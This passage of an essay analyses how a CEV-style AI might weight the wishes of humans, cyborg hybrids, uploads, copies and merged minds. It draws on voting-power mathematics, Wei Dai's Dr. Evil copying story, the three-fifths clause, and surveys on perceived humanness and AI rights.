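Lindner and Machover prove that, under certain conditions, voters' relative power approaches their relative weights as an electorate grows. One of their theorems requires the weights to be whole numbers from a finite list, and the weights that keep recurring to have a greatest common divisor of 1. Suppose humans have two ballots each and hybrids have one. The divisor condition fails if only humans keep joining, because the only recurring weight is 2, but it holds if hybrids keep joining too, because 1 then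 also recurs. A designer who wants half a vote to mean half the power in a simple majority vote therefore needs a large population of hybrids, or some way to avoid counting whole ballots.

### Blocs of extrapolated volitions

These results also assume that people vote independently. Kirsch (2007), in *On Penrose's Square-root Law and Beyond*, studies what happens when they don't. He was looking for fair weights for countries of different sizes, but the mathematics also applies to groups of humans and hybrids. In one of his models, a shared belief or interest pushes everyone the same way on a given question. In another, voters tend to follow the majority.

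A shared bias among voters can make the winning margin much larger. Among 10,000 independent voters, the winning side leads by about 80 votes on average. If a shared bias is equally likely to fall anywhere between unanimous opposition and unanimous support, the average lead is about 5,000. A few hybrids would then hardly ever be decisive as individuals. Kirsch doubts that voters are independent in many real systems, citing a statistical study by Gelman, Katz and Bafumi.

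Independence is an even less natural assumption for CEV, because Yudkowsky hoped that extrapolation would bring many people closer together. Those who still disagreed might form a few large blocs, each with a settled philosophy.

Suppose that 100 humans form two blocs of 50, and 20 hybrids, each with weight w, form a third. This is the case of Ana, Ben and the hybrid on a larger scale. The hybrids have as much power as either human bloc if w is above 0 and below 5. If the human blocs instead have 60 and 40 members, the larger one can decide everything alone, and the hybrids have no power, if w is below 1. A weight of 0.5 therefore gives the hybrids a third of the power in the first case and none in the second. The designer must choose the weight before anyone knows how humanity will divide.

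Felsenthal and Machover would distinguish the power that voters get from a voting rule alone from the power they actually have once their opinions are known. They focus on the first kind, which seems right for designers who choose a rule before they know anyone's extrapolated opinions. But these designers also chose a process that tends to make opinions converge, so they would be wrong to calculate a weight's effect as if everyone voted by tossing a coin.

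### A limit on the loss in a weighted sum

A weighted sum suits CEV better than a headcount, and even a small weight has some effect on the sum. The AI's choice can still switch suddenly, but the loss from keeping the old choice is limited.

Suppose every utility is between 0 and 1. Let x be the best outcome under the old weights and y the best under the new ones. Old(x) and New(x) are the totals for x under the two sets of weights, and D is the sum of the changes in everyone's weights, ignoring plus and minus signs. Then

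New(y) ≤ Old(y) + D

Old(y) ≤ Old(x)

Old(x) ≤ New(x) + D

The first and third lines are true because no utility is above 1, so changing the weights can't move any outcome's total by more than D. The second is true because x was the best outcome under the old weights. Together, the lines show that New(y) is at most New(x) + 2D, so under the new weights, x falls short of y by at most twice the total change in weights. This limit can be lowered to D, because each change in weight affects the comparison only through the difference between that being's utilities for x and y, which is at most 1.

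In the earlier example, with utilities divided by ten, outcome A gives Ana, Ben and the hybrid 0.6, 0.5 and 0.1, and outcome B gives them 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8.

| Hybrid's weight | Total for A | Total for B | Choice | Hybrid's own utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 1.175 | 1.200 | B | 0.8 |
| 0.70 | 1.170 | 1.160 | A | 0.1 |

Lowering the weight from 0.75 to 0.70 makes the AI switch from B to A. If the AI kept B at the lower weight, the total would be 0.01 below the best available, well within the limit of 0.10. But the hybrid loses 0.7 in the switch, which is most of what it had.

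The limit applies to the total, so it doesn't protect any individual. At the critical weight of about 0.71, the two outcomes have equal totals but are very different for the hybrid. The same jump would occur even if the weight fell by only a millionth as it crossed that point.

This should reassure a designer who is worried about the total and can't decide between two nearby weights, but it should not reassure the hybrid. It is also less reassuring when there are many hybrids, because D adds up the changes for all of them. If 300 hybrids drop from a full vote to 0.2 each, D is 240. With 100 baseline humans, no outcome can have a total above 160 under the new weights, so the limit is not useful.

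### Where the sharp line goes

Fractional weights were supposed to remove the sharp line from the series of small replacements. If each operation takes 0.001 of a vote from the woman, her weight has no large drops, but it still first falls below 1 at one operation and reaches 0 at another.

The first of these points matters whenever she and a neighbour want opposite things equally strongly and nobody else cares. Before the first operation, their wishes balance and the AI might toss a coin, but afterwards her weight is 0.999 and she loses every such dispute. The last operation matters most for wishes that only she has. Suppose she wants to keep her old letters and nobody else minds either way. The AI still has a reason to keep them when her weight is 0.001, but not when it drops to 0.

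In a simple-majority vote with Ana and Ben, she keeps a full vote's power through the first 999 operations and loses it all at the last. Under a two-thirds rule, she loses it all at the first. The operations in between lower her weight by 0.998 but don't change her power under either rule.

A designer could avoid both points with the bell-shaped curve for similarity, which is almost flat near 1 and never reaches 0. But then enough very simple programs could outweigh humanity, and a cut-off to prevent that would be another sharp line.

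Fractions have an advantage when the AI makes many separate decisions. Suppose it makes 1,000, and the weights at which they turn against the woman are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Each operation changes about one decision if her weight is a fraction, whereas a single operation changes all 1,000 under an all-or-nothing line. Two women who are one operation apart would live very similar lives under fractional weights, even though each decision still has its own jump. This is a better defence of fractions than the smoothness of the weight itself, but it fails if CEV makes one enormous choice about the future, because that choice has only one or a few critical weights.

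### Lotteries

If the designer wants outcomes to change as gradually as weights do, the AI could choose at random. Arbital suggests something like a coin toss when two people want different juices and no juice would please both. With fractional weights, the AI could pick one being with a chance proportional to its weight and follow that being's wishes. Unlike drawing the electorate by lot, which determines only who may vote, this lottery decides the result.

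With Ana, Ben and a hybrid of weight w, the hybrid's chance is w/(2 + w), which is 20% at a weight of 0.5 and a third at a weight of 1. In the example above, lowering the hybrid's weight from 0.75 to 0.70 reduces its expected utility from about 0.29 to 0.28. Under the weighted sum, the same change reduced its utility by 0.7.

The lottery is smooth only in its probabilities. Once the AI draws a name, the hybrid gets either A or B, and a single draw may decide the whole future. The lottery can also miss a good compromise. Suppose the two humans' favourite is worth 1 to each of them and 0 to the hybrid, the hybrid's favourite is worth 0 to the humans and 1 to the hybrid, and a compromise is worth 0.9 to everyone. At a weight of 0.5, the lottery gives each human an expected utility of 0.8 and the hybrid 0.2. All three would be better off with the compromise, but the AI never chooses it because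 it is nobody's favourite.

Weighted Nash bargaining would find the compromise, and its expected results also change gradually with the weight. But it needs a fallback, and Cederborg's objection rules out using this lottery as one.

### Shares of resources

The AI could instead divide resources in proportion to weight and let each being decide how to use its share. A hybrid with a weight of 0.5 would get a fifth of the energy, and Ana and Ben would get two fifths each. Nobody has to win a vote, and a small change in weight makes only a small change in the hybrid's share. In the earlier example, weighted Nash bargaining also divided the energy in proportion to weight.

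Shares work well for private wishes, such as what kind of home to live in. They don't settle questions that need one answer for everybody, such as whether anyone may create artificial people in order to hurt them. If the AI lets each being follow its own wishes on that question, one owner with a tiny share can do what everyone else finds monstrous. The AI would need another way to decide which uses of a share to forbid, and the weights would matter in that decision too.

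Proportional shares also do not depend on how much each being gains from its resources. If the hybrid gains a thousand times as much as a human from the same amount of energy, most of the energy still goes to the humans, and the total gain is far lower than it could be. A designer who wants to protect humans from such beings may accept that loss, but it is large on any view in which the total matters.

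It is also unclear which resources to divide. The commenter below Arbital's article who doubted that equal weights were the obvious rule imagines becoming dictator of the world and trying to be fair. The commenter expects people to have reasonable objections both to dividing everything equally among living humans and to leaving everything as it is. Hybrids raise the same choice, because a rich engineer with half a share in new resources could still own more than most baseline humans unless the AI also took his existing property.

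Even when shares change smoothly with weight, the lives they support can change abruptly. Suppose the hybrid's modules need at least 21% of the energy to run. Its share reaches that level at a weight of about 0.53, so at a weight of 0.5 the modules stop. A similar problem arises at the bottom of the scale. If the AI creates enormous wealth, a thousandth of a human's share might be plenty for a comfortable life. The woman could then live comfortably through the first 999 operations and be left with nothing after the last one. A guaranteed minimum for everyone would prevent this, but the designer would have to make a yes-or-no decision about who counts as "everyone".

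## Incentives to copy, split, merge or avoid enhancement

If every member of humanity gets a vote or a share of resources, people who know this in advance have a reason to change who the members are. Someone could copy himself to gain votes, and a government could discourage brain implants to avoid losing votes. Equal weights already reward copying, and giving each copy a fraction of a vote doesn't remove the reward. Fractional weights also give people a new reason to refuse or undo an enhancement that would lower their weight.

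### A trillion copies of one man

Wei Dai turned this problem into a short story on LessWrong in 2010. The story is set in 2045, when a villain called Dr. Evil is racing the Singularity Institute, an AI research organisation, to build the first machine intelligence. The Institute is running the final tests on its AI and will start CEV in a week. Dr. Evil can make uploads, but they run too slowly to help him catch up.

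Then he sees that he could win by copying himself instead. CEV gives all humans equal weight, and uploads surely count as human, so if he made a trillion copies of himself, everyone else together would have less than 1% of the weight. He can store only a few hundred uploads, but a trillion identical copies would compress to little more than the size of one. The AI might not count identical copies separately, so he gives each copy a different experience before adding it to the archive. The copies still have almost everything in common, and the archive just fits. He then only has to wait for the week to pass.

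The experience could be as small as each copy seeing a different twelve-digit number, of which there are exactly a trillion. Storing the numbers would take about five terabytes, but a short program could generate them instead. It would then be hard to say whether a trillion people exist, or only one upload and instructions for making the rest. One reader of the story argued that the copies are mostly potential people, because they can't become distinct until someone runs them, and that ordinary humans have even more potential copies. This is a good reply to the compressed archive, but it fails once Dr. Evil has the resources to run the copies.

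Other readers hoped that CEV would need no extra protection, because Dr. Evil might become kinder after enough reflection, or his copies might cancel out because each wants to be the one in charge. But he might still be cruel after reflection, and if he wants the world to follow his principles rather than to rule it in person, his copies all want the same thing and would not cancel out.

The AI also can't solve the problem by looking for bad intentions. One reader imagined a scientist who has never heard of CEV and copies himself a trillion times to test a different hypothesis with each copy. He plans to merge them when one finds the answer, but CEV starts while they are still working. Although he isn't cheating, the designer still has to decide how many votes he gets.

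### Why a smaller fraction is not enough

Suppose the designer sets each being's weight according to its own state, such as its living tissue, its abilities or its similarity to a reference human. A copy with one extra memory is in almost the same state as the original, so it gets almost the same weight. If each copy has a weight of w, n copies hold n × w votes. The table compares the votes of a trillion copies with those of eight billion baseline humans, who have one vote each.

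| Weight of each copy | Votes held by the copies | Share of all votes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 billion | 99.2% |
| 0.5 | 500 billion | 98.4% |
| 0.01 | 10 billion | 55.6% |
| 0.001 | 1 billion | 11.1% |

At a weight of 0.001, Dr. Evil loses his majority, but he can get it back by making a hundred times as many copies. The retired teacher's upload, who has never copied himself, loses 99.9% of his vote. The rule treats the two alike because it weights each being by its own state, which doesn't include how many copies of it exist.

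A weight of 0 for uploads would stop Dr. Evil's plan, but it would also exclude the teacher. It would not stop someone from mass-producing hybrids with just enough living tissue to qualify. To discourage copying without excluding honest uploads, the designer has to consider more than the individual being.

### Discounting by resemblance

Some of Dai's readers wanted to treat very similar minds as a group. In a simple version of this idea, a mind's weight is 1 divided by the sum of its resemblances to every mind, including itself. Resemblance runs from 0 for minds with nothing in common to 1 for identical minds. A mind that has nothing in common with any other has a total of 1 and gets a full vote. A trillion nearly identical copies each have a total of almost a trillion, so together they get about one vote.

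This defeats Dr. Evil but also takes votes from almost everyone else. Suppose that 100 people are all 0.9 alike and one loner resembles nobody. Each of the 100 has a total resemblance of 1 + 99 × 0.9 = 90.1, and so a weight of 1/90.1, or about 0.011. Together they get about 1.11 votes, while the loner gets 1. Adding more people to the group would hardly help, because its total weight can't exceed 1 divided by the resemblance between its members. Eight billion such people would still share about 1.11 votes.

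That is a poor fit for CEV, which looks for wishes that many people share. The engineer could also gain votes under the rule by adding modules that made him less like anyone else. One of Dai's readers compared the idea to an election in which each party gets one vote, however many people support it.

Dr. Evil could get around the rule by varying traits that don't affect what his copies want, such as taste in music or knowledge of languages. If this lowered their resemblance to each other from 0.9 to 0.01, the limit on their combined weight would rise from 1.11 to 100 votes. He could also use the rule against Ana by making a million copies of her, each edited to want what he wants but with a resemblance of 0.9 to her and to the other copies. Ana's weight would fall to about one 900,000th of a vote, and the edited copies would hold nearly all of the group's 1.11 votes.

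The designer could avoid most of this damage by ignoring any resemblance below 0.99. Ordinary people would then keep full votes, and only near-duplicates would share votes. But copies that differed by slightly more than 1% would each get a full vote. If every new copy needed 1% of an upload's storage, space for 300 uploads would hold about 30,000 copies. That is far fewer than a trillion, though Dr. Evil could store many more if a short program could generate the differences.

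### Weighting by computing time

Another reader suggested weighting people by how much computing time they will have in the future. Archived copies would then count only if someone was going to run them. Dr. Evil would have 30 votes whether his computers ran 300 uploads at a tenth of human speed or 30 at full speed, so he could gain votes by adding computers but not by making more copies. An upload that ran a thousand times as fast as a brain would have a thousand votes. The reader accepted that people who could afford more computing power would have an advantage, but thought it smaller than the advantage from unlimited copying.

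Future computing time also depends on what the AI does. If it switches off the hybrids' modules, the hybrids will have little computing time and deserve little weight. They deserve more if it keeps the modules running. The AI would need the weights before it could work out the computing times that the weights depend on.

The designer could instead weight people by their past experience, but an 80-year-old would then have 20 times the weight of a four-year-old. Bostrom and Shulman hold that running a program twice produces twice as much conscious experience as running it once, so Dr. Evil could increase an upload's weight by running the same pleasant afternoon repeatedly. Counting only unique hours would rule out exact repeats, but he could make each run unique by showing the upload a different number.

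### Dividing one vote among copies

*Ideas wanted*, an online post about democracy among uploads, discusses what happens to "one person, one vote" when a person can be copied repeatedly. One answer is to keep one vote for each original person and divide it equally among the original and any copies. If the teacher's upload makes three copies of himself, each of the four has a quarter of a vote. As long as they want the same things, their combined influence in a weighted sum is the same as his was alone, so he gains nothing by copying himself.

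In a majority vote, splitting a fixed weight can still change someone's power. *False-Name Manipulations in Weighted Voting Games* (Aziz, Bachrach and colleagues, 2014) studies voters who divide their weight between two identities. It measures power with the Banzhaf index and the Shapley–Shubik index. The latter applies the Shapley value to voting, so a voter contributes only by turning a losing coalition into a winning one. In one set of examples, three voters have two votes each, and so a third of the power each, before one of them splits into two voters with one vote each.

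| Votes needed, out of 6 | Combined Shapley–Shubik index after the split | Combined Banzhaf index after the split |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 5 | 1/6 | 1/4 |
| 6 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

If a proposal needs all six votes, every voter has a veto, so two identities have more power than one. If it needs five, each two-vote voter can block it alone, but the two new voters can block it only together.

Aziz and colleagues prove a limit on what the manipulator can gain from this kind of split. With n voters, splitting in two multiplies a voter's Shapley–Shubik index by at most 2n/(n + 1), which is always less than 2. It can also divide the index by as much as (n + 1)/2. With 101 voters, the largest gain is a factor of 1.98 and the largest loss a factor of 51. The Banzhaf index can at most double. By contrast, Dr. Evil's gain has no limit when each copy gets a full vote.

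These limits apply to splitting into two identities, and splitting into more does not always help. Suppose two voters have five votes each and a proposal needs six. One of them can raise their Shapley–Shubik index from 1/2 to 2/3 by splitting in two, but splitting into five voters with one vote each would lower it to 1/6.

There is probably no method that quickly finds a good split in every case, but finding one seems easy in practice. Aziz and colleagues generated random voting games with 5 to 24 players and tried every way of dividing one player's weight into two whole numbers. In more than 92% of the games, at least one split raised the player's power, whichever index they used. Most splits lowered it, however. Under a fixed budget of votes, someone who copied himself for innocent reasons might therefore lose power, while a manipulator who did the calculations first would usually gain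 some.

Dr. Evil could exploit a bigger loophole than copying by training new minds from scratch to share his goals and claiming that each was an original person. The designer would need a rule for how much of a mind can come from someone else before it counts as a copy. Ordinary parents also pass on some of their values, but their children don't have to share their parents' votes.

The rule can also be unfair to the copies. After 50 years, the teacher's four successors might have different friends, jobs and opinions, but each would still have a quarter of a vote. If a thief copied an upload without permission, the victim would lose half a vote. The authorities would also have to find every copy, including those on private computers. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that a digital mind could inspect such computers, report any crimes and then discard its other memories of the search.

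### Counting only people who existed on a certain date

A cut-off date would exclude anyone who came into existence later. If the Institute had counted only people who were alive a year before it announced CEV, Dr. Evil's archive would have come too late. But if it announced a future date, everyone who wanted more votes would hurry to make copies before then.

One of Dai's readers suggested running CEV in secret so that nobody could prepare for it, but added that the public would have good reason to distrust any organisation that did so. A cut-off date in the past is easier to defend because the organisation can announce it openly. But it leaves out babies born after that date, whom Yudkowsky would include. It also does not by itself stop people who qualify from copying themselves, because the designer still has to decide which of their copies holds the vote. A cut-off date therefore works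 best together with a fixed vote for each original person.

Another reader pointed out that Dr. Evil could increase his share more simply by killing everyone who disagreed with him. A past date would remove that incentive only if the AI still counted the people who had died since. The AI would have to reconstruct their wishes from whatever records they left, which might be impossible.

### The merged sisters

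Giving the merged sisters one vote instead of two would penalize them for merging. The rule would also reward temporary separation, since a merged being could split in two just before the AI counted the votes and merge again the next day. If merged beings got 2.5 votes instead, people who barely knew each other would have a reason to merge.

In a weighted sum, the two sisters have no incentive to merge or to avoid merging only if the merged being has a weight of exactly two. But that gives one being twice the weight of any baseline human, and a merger of a thousand people would have a thousand votes. A designer therefore can't limit every being to one vote without penalising mergers. The compromise of 1.5 votes has both faults, since the sisters lose half a vote by merging and still outweigh any baseline human.

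Even if the merged being gets two votes, the sisters' combined influence may change, because they may have disagreed. Suppose one wanted to move to Mars with a strength of 3 and the other wanted to stay on Earth with a strength of 2. Together they added 1 in favour of Mars. If the merged being takes the average of their wishes, it wants to go to Mars with a strength of 0.5, and its two votes also add 1. If it keeps only the first sister's wish, its two votes add 6.

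In a vote, the effect of merging depends on the rule for passing proposals. Suppose the two sisters and Ben are the only voters, with one vote each. Under a simple majority, the sisters together have two thirds of the power, and if they merge, their two votes decide everything. If a proposal needs all three votes, merging reduces their share from two thirds to a half, because they give up one of their two vetoes. Aziz and colleagues prove that under unanimity, no group can increase its combined power by merging.

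Some philosophers would say that the merged being is still two people. On this view, called multiple occupancy, different people can share all their parts for a time, as two bus routes can share a stretch of road. David Lewis applied it to both merging and splitting. A designer who accepts this view has a reason to give the two sisters two votes after the merger, even though they share one body and one mind.

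But the same view implies that someone who will later split is already more than one person. Briggs and Nolan (2015), in *Utility Monsters for the Fission Age*, imagine six friends sharing a cherry pie. A sixth of the pie gives each of them 32 units of enjoyment, and each further slice gives half as much as the one before, so a whole pie gives 63. One of the friends then reveals that doctors will divide him into 100 people next week. If multiple occupancy is true, there are already 100 people in his chair. If he gets the whole pie, the other five lose 160 units between them, but each of the hundred gains 31, or 3,100 in total. Maximising total enjoyment therefore means giving him the whole pie.

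A designer who used multiple occupancy to give the sisters two votes would also have to give this man 100 votes before his operation. Dr. Evil would not need an archive either if he were certain to copy himself later. Briggs and Nolan also discuss Methuselah, Lewis's example of a man who lives for 969 years and changes completely every 137 years. On Lewis's account, every 137-year stretch of his life is a different person. If time is infinitely divisible, infinitely many people occupy his body at his 300th birthday party, and an upload that lived as long could claim infinitely many votes.

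Lewis avoided some of these results by counting people who share all their parts at a given time as one person at that time. Briggs and Nolan think this doesn't help someone who wants to make the world better overall, because that person cares about all times. The objection seems much weaker for votes, because the AI has to count them at a particular time, when the man in the chair would have one vote. But the merged sisters would also have only one vote between them, so they would again lose a vote by merging.

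Briggs and Nolan prefer to add up welfare over stages of people's lives rather than over people, which avoids counting the man's enjoyment of the pie 100 times. This works for welfare but doesn't determine how many votes a future split should bring. They also show why counting the products of a split in full can be bad for the people who split. In their example, doctors can divide a dying patient in two, and each resulting person has slightly more than half the well-being the patient would have had. Someone who wants the largest total must approve the operation and keep repeating it. If each new person also had a full vote, someone might agree to such an operation to gain influence, even though everyone it produced would have a worse life.

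### Refusing or reversing an enhancement

Fractional weights also give people a reason to avoid enhancement. Suppose the lawyer's memory device would reduce her weight from 1 to 0.9. Losing a tenth of one vote among eight billion is a very weak reason to give up a perfect memory. She might care more if the AI divided resources in proportion to weight, because she would then lose a tenth of her share. But even that might not stop her if the AI made everyone enormously rich.

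A large group has a much stronger motive. Suppose, with invented numbers, that humanity consists of two blocs of four billion people who want opposite futures equally strongly. If 1% of one bloc get implants that halve their weight, that bloc loses 20 million votes and therefore the decision. Its leaders would have a reason to ban implants, and also to give them away to people in the other bloc.

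If both blocs adopted implants at the same rate, neither would lose influence and everyone could enjoy the benefits. But each bloc could gain influence by holding back while the other adopted them, so both might refuse. An agreement could prevent this, though each side would need a way to check the other's implants.

People with removable devices could take them out before the AI counted the votes and put them back afterwards, but the woman whose surgeons have replaced her brain tissue couldn't do this. A stroke patient could have her implant removed, but she might no longer recognise her children. Low weights for artificial parts would therefore most disadvantage people who couldn't do without them, and would have little effect on someone who had bought a device for convenience.

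Weighting by mental capacity would reverse the incentive to avoid enhancement. People would rush to add modules that raised their scores, and anyone who couldn't afford them or didn't want them would lose influence.

The designer could avoid both problems by giving one vote to everyone who was alive on a past date, whatever they later became. If copies also divided a vote and merged beings added theirs together, nobody could gain weight by copying, splitting, merging, enhancing themselves or avoiding enhancement. But fractions would then no longer measure how human someone is. The lawyer and the engineer would have one vote each, the teacher's upload would inherit the teacher's vote, the merged sisters would have two, and only copies who shared a vote would have fractions.

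### The three-fifths clause and the makers of hybrids

Some hybrids might have no earlier person whose vote they could inherit. For example, a company might grow brain tissue, connect it to artificial modules and train the result to do a job. Giving such beings a fractional weight could benefit somebody else, as the three-fifths clause of the US Constitution benefited slaveholding states.

The three-fifths clause based each state's seats in the House of Representatives and its share of direct taxes on its free population plus three fifths of its enslaved population. According to New World Encyclopedia's *Three-fifths Compromise*, the ratio came from an earlier proposed amendment to the Articles of Confederation. Teaching American History's *Debates in the Constitutional Convention* points out that free African Americans counted as whole persons, though people sometimes read the clause as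 a statement that a Black person was three fifths of a human being.

The enslaved people could not vote, so the extra seats increased the influence of those who could. The Heritage Guide to the Constitution's *Three-fifths Clause* notes that Southern delegates would have been pleased to count enslaved people as full persons. To see why, suppose one state has 100 free and 50 enslaved inhabitants, another has 100 free inhabitants, and the two states divide the seats between them.

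| Fraction for each enslaved person | First state's count | First state's share of seats |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 50% |
| 3/5 | 130 | 56.5% |
| 1 | 150 | 60% |

A higher fraction would have looked more respectful, but it would have given slaveholders more power over the people they enslaved. A fraction of 0 would have been best for the enslaved people as long as they had no vote.

CEV differs in that the AI consults the hybrid's own extrapolated volition, rather than letting an owner cast its vote. The comparison still applies if the owner has decided what the hybrid wants. Suppose a company with 1,000 owners builds a million hybrids and trains them to put its interests first. The hybrids would add 500,000 votes for the company's aims at a weight of 0.5, and a million at a weight of 1. The company would then have a strong reason to campaign for the equality of hybrids, and the designer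 could learn little from its support about what was good for them.

Extrapolation might weaken the company's influence. A hybrid that learned how the company had trained it, and had time to think, might decide that it wanted something else. But the company could also train hybrids to approve of their training. Bostrom and Shulman raise a similar concern about AI labour, warning that consent is not a reliable safeguard when someone can engineer it, or when an unusually compliant mind can copy itself into an enormous exploited underclass.

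In 1868 the Fourteenth Amendment replaced the three-fifths rule with a count of "the whole number of persons in each State" (quoted in Constituting America's *Article I, Section 02, Clause 3 of the United States Constitution*). It also reduces the representation of any state that denies adult male citizens the vote. A designer could copy this approach by giving every hybrid a full vote and taking votes from any maker who controlled what its hybrids wanted. But the company's owners have only 1,000 votes to lose and a million to gain, so the penalty would not deter them.

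The designer could instead treat the hybrids as copies of the owners and divide the owners' 1,000 votes among all 1,001,000 owners and hybrids. The company would then gain nothing by building more hybrids. But each hybrid would have about a thousandth of a vote, even if it later developed wishes of its own, so a rule meant to restrain the hybrids' makers would mostly burden the hybrids.

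## Surveys and experiments on how people rate partly artificial humans

A designer who has no convincing theory of who counts as human could ask the public. If most people thought of the engineer with artificial modules as about 0.7 of a human, a weight of 0.7 would at least reflect their view rather than only the designer's. Researchers have studied how people see enhanced minds, uploads and sentient AI, and others have measured the degree to which people see various groups as human. None of the studies reviewed here measured how many votes people think a partly human being should have, and the best-tested scale of humanness also measures hostility.

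### Enhancing an ability and restoring one

In *Human or Robot?*, Castelo, Schmitt and Sarvary (2019) studied why consumers are reluctant to use products that radically improve their mental abilities. They found that dehumanization plays a key role. By this they mean denying that a person has emotional ability and likening them to a robot. In their first study, participants dehumanized people who had enhanced their abilities beyond normal levels, but not people who had used the same products to restore lost abilities.

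If this is also true of implants, people would see the lawyer with the perfect memory as less human than a stroke patient with the same device. Weighting by biological share can't match that judgment, because both women have the same amount of artificial material in their heads. Weighting by similarity matches it better, because the device moves the patient towards the average and the lawyer away from it. But someone can find a colleague cold and robotic without doubting her right to vote, so the finding doesn't show that people would give the lawyer less weight.

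Seeming robotic is also only one way to seem less than human. *The Ascent of Man* (Kteily, Bruneau and colleagues, 2015) describes a model with two sets of traits. Reasoning, refinement and civility distinguish humans from animals, while warmth and emotion are typical of humans and missing in machines. A group can score low on one set and high on the other. In one study the paper cites, Anglo-Australians rated ethnic Chinese people lower than themselves on the second set but higher on the first. People might judge the lawyer similarly. If they gave her invented scores of 1.2 for reasoning and 0.8 for warmth, her average would be 1, even though nobody thought she was an ordinary human.

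More recent experiments have tested whether enhancement can make someone seem more than human. *Served by a Cyborg* (Hess, Mende and colleagues, 2024) reports three studies of how customers respond to employees with exoskeletons or smart glasses in health care and retail. The studies examined both dehumanization and "superhumanization" as possible reasons for customers' reactions. They provide little evidence about moral or political standing because they measured satisfaction and loyalty, and because smart glasses are removable.

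### Approval of mind uploading

*What makes people approve or condemn mind upload technology?* (Laakasuo, Drosinou and colleagues, 2018) used a story that resembles the series of small replacements. Tiny machines enter a scientist's brain, replace his neurons one by one and copy each neuron's function to a computer. When they have finished, his body goes limp and he wakes up inside the computer. The four studies had 952 participants: 268 Americans recruited online, 381 visitors to a Finnish library and 303 Finnish students. Participants rated statements on seven-point scales, including one that the scientist should be punished.

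In one experiment, 160 library visitors each read one of four versions of a story in which a scientist moved his mind into a computer, an android, a chimpanzee or an artificial brain. Their approval did not differ significantly between versions. Laakasuo and colleagues conclude that people who object do so because of the transfer itself, wherever the mind ends up. That may be right, but only about 40 people read each version, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference.

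The participants' own attitudes made more difference. People who cared about moral purity disapproved more, and people who knew a lot of science fiction approved more. In two of the studies, people who were more sensitive to sexual disgust also disapproved more. In the student sample, these three traits together explained only about 9% of the variation in approval.

People who were more anxious about death also tended to approve of uploading. Laakasuo and colleagues take this as a sign that the public sees uploading as extending life, not as dying. If so, people might be willing to let the retired teacher's upload inherit his vote. But the evidence is weak, because the link was no longer significant once the analysis included sexual disgust.

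The questions were about what the scientist had done, so the answers don't show to what degree participants considered the upload human. A participant could want to ban uploading and still give a full vote to anyone already uploaded, just as someone who thinks a couple was wrong to hire a surrogate mother can still believe that the child has the same rights as any other.

### A slider from ape to human

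Kteily and colleagues asked people to rate humanness directly, though only for ordinary human groups. They showed participants the "Ascent of Man" picture, in which five silhouettes progress from an ape-like ancestor to an upright modern human. Participants moved a slider under the picture to show how evolved they considered the average member of each of 13 groups, and the researchers converted each position into a number from 0 to 100.

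For the first study, the researchers recruited 201 Americans online and analysed the answers of 172, leaving out participants with Asian, Latino or Middle Eastern backgrounds because such groups were among those being rated. The participants rated Europeans and Japanese people about as highly as Americans, but rated Mexican immigrants, Chinese people and South Koreans significantly lower. On average, Arabs were rated 10.6 points below Americans and Muslims 14.0 points below.

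The instructions had told participants that some people seem "no different than lower animals", which might have encouraged low ratings. Kteily and colleagues therefore showed the scale without instructions to another 96 Americans. This group's average ratings were nearly the same, at 91 for Americans and 78 for Muslims.

A designer who turned those two averages into weights would give every Muslim about 0.85 of an American's vote. Everyone the participants rated was a baseline human, so the 0.15 gap reflects the raters' attitudes. Kteily and colleagues found that such ratings fell immediately after the Boston Marathon bombings and the murder of Lee Rigby in Woolwich, London. A weight based on the scale could therefore fall suddenly because of a crime that almost nobody in the group had committed. People who gave the lowest ratings were also more likely to support torture and violent retaliation.

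Ratings of hybrids could be just as unreliable. If the public rated the engineer at 80, part of the missing 20 might reflect a considered view about artificial modules, and part might be resentment because people like him were taking their jobs. The designer could also ask participants how much they disliked hybrids and try to subtract the hostility. That would probably not remove all of it, because Kteily and colleagues found that ratings on the scale predicted hostile attitudes even after they controlled for ordinary prejudice. A better check would be to have the same participants rate several human groups. If they rated a group of baseline humans at 78, their 80 for the engineer would be poor evidence about his modules.

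The picture is also unsuited to partly human beings because it only runs from animals to modern humans. A participant who thinks of the upload as a machine, or as something beyond humanity, has no sensible place to put the slider.

### Grading and drawing a line

An average of 78 could come from many people who answered near 100 and a few who answered near 0. Even intermediate answers don't show that anyone thinks humanness comes in degrees, since a slider makes such answers easy to give. In the group of 96, the ratings of Muslims had a standard deviation of 31, compared with 17 for Americans, so people disagreed much more about Muslims than about Americans, which the two averages don't show.

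In the following example, which uses invented answers, four people say how much weight the woman should have at five stages of the surgery that replaces her brain. Each sets a sharp cutoff at a different point.

| Share of her brain replaced | First person | Second person | Third person | Fourth person | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 30% | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
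| 50% | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 70% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 90% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose four people rate a woman who becomes more artificial in four stages. If each person drops her from full weight to zero at a different stage, the average falls by a quarter at each stage, even though nobody gave her a fraction. The averages would be the same if all four people lowered her weight by a quarter each time. To find out whether people treat humanness as a matter of degree, researchers would have to look at each person's answers across the whole series. The findings on enhancement, uploading and the "Ascent of Man" don't settle the question.

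### Respect, rights and votes for artificial minds

Surveys about sentient AI come closer to the question of standing. Since 2021, the Sentience Institute, a research organisation, has surveyed Americans about AI's moral and social position. In 2023, 71% agreed that sentient AI deserves to be treated with respect, and 38% supported legal rights for it. Neither figure measures support for giving AI a vote, because respect concerns how others treat a being and "legal rights" could mean anything from protection against cruelty to full citizenship.

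In the latest published wave, from late 2024, the institute put the same questions to 1,099 people in a nationally representative sample and 1,510 people on Prolific, an online platform that many researchers use (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026, *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*). In the representative sample, 66% supported a ban on developing sentient AI, compared with 57% on Prolific. The two samples differed significantly on 82% of the questions, and the Prolific sample showed less moral concern for AI even after the researchers allowed for demographic differences. A designer who took a weight from an online panel could therefore misjudge the public by a wide margin. The same caution seems sensible for the American participants in the uploading study and the first "Ascent of Man" study, who came from a different platform, Amazon's Mechanical Turk.

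Wanting a ban on sentient AI is consistent with thinking that any that exists deserves respect, because people may want to prevent the creation of beings who could be mistreated. Respondents may also have had very different systems in mind. In the representative sample, 17% believed that sentient AI already existed, 45% believed it didn't, and 38% weren't sure.

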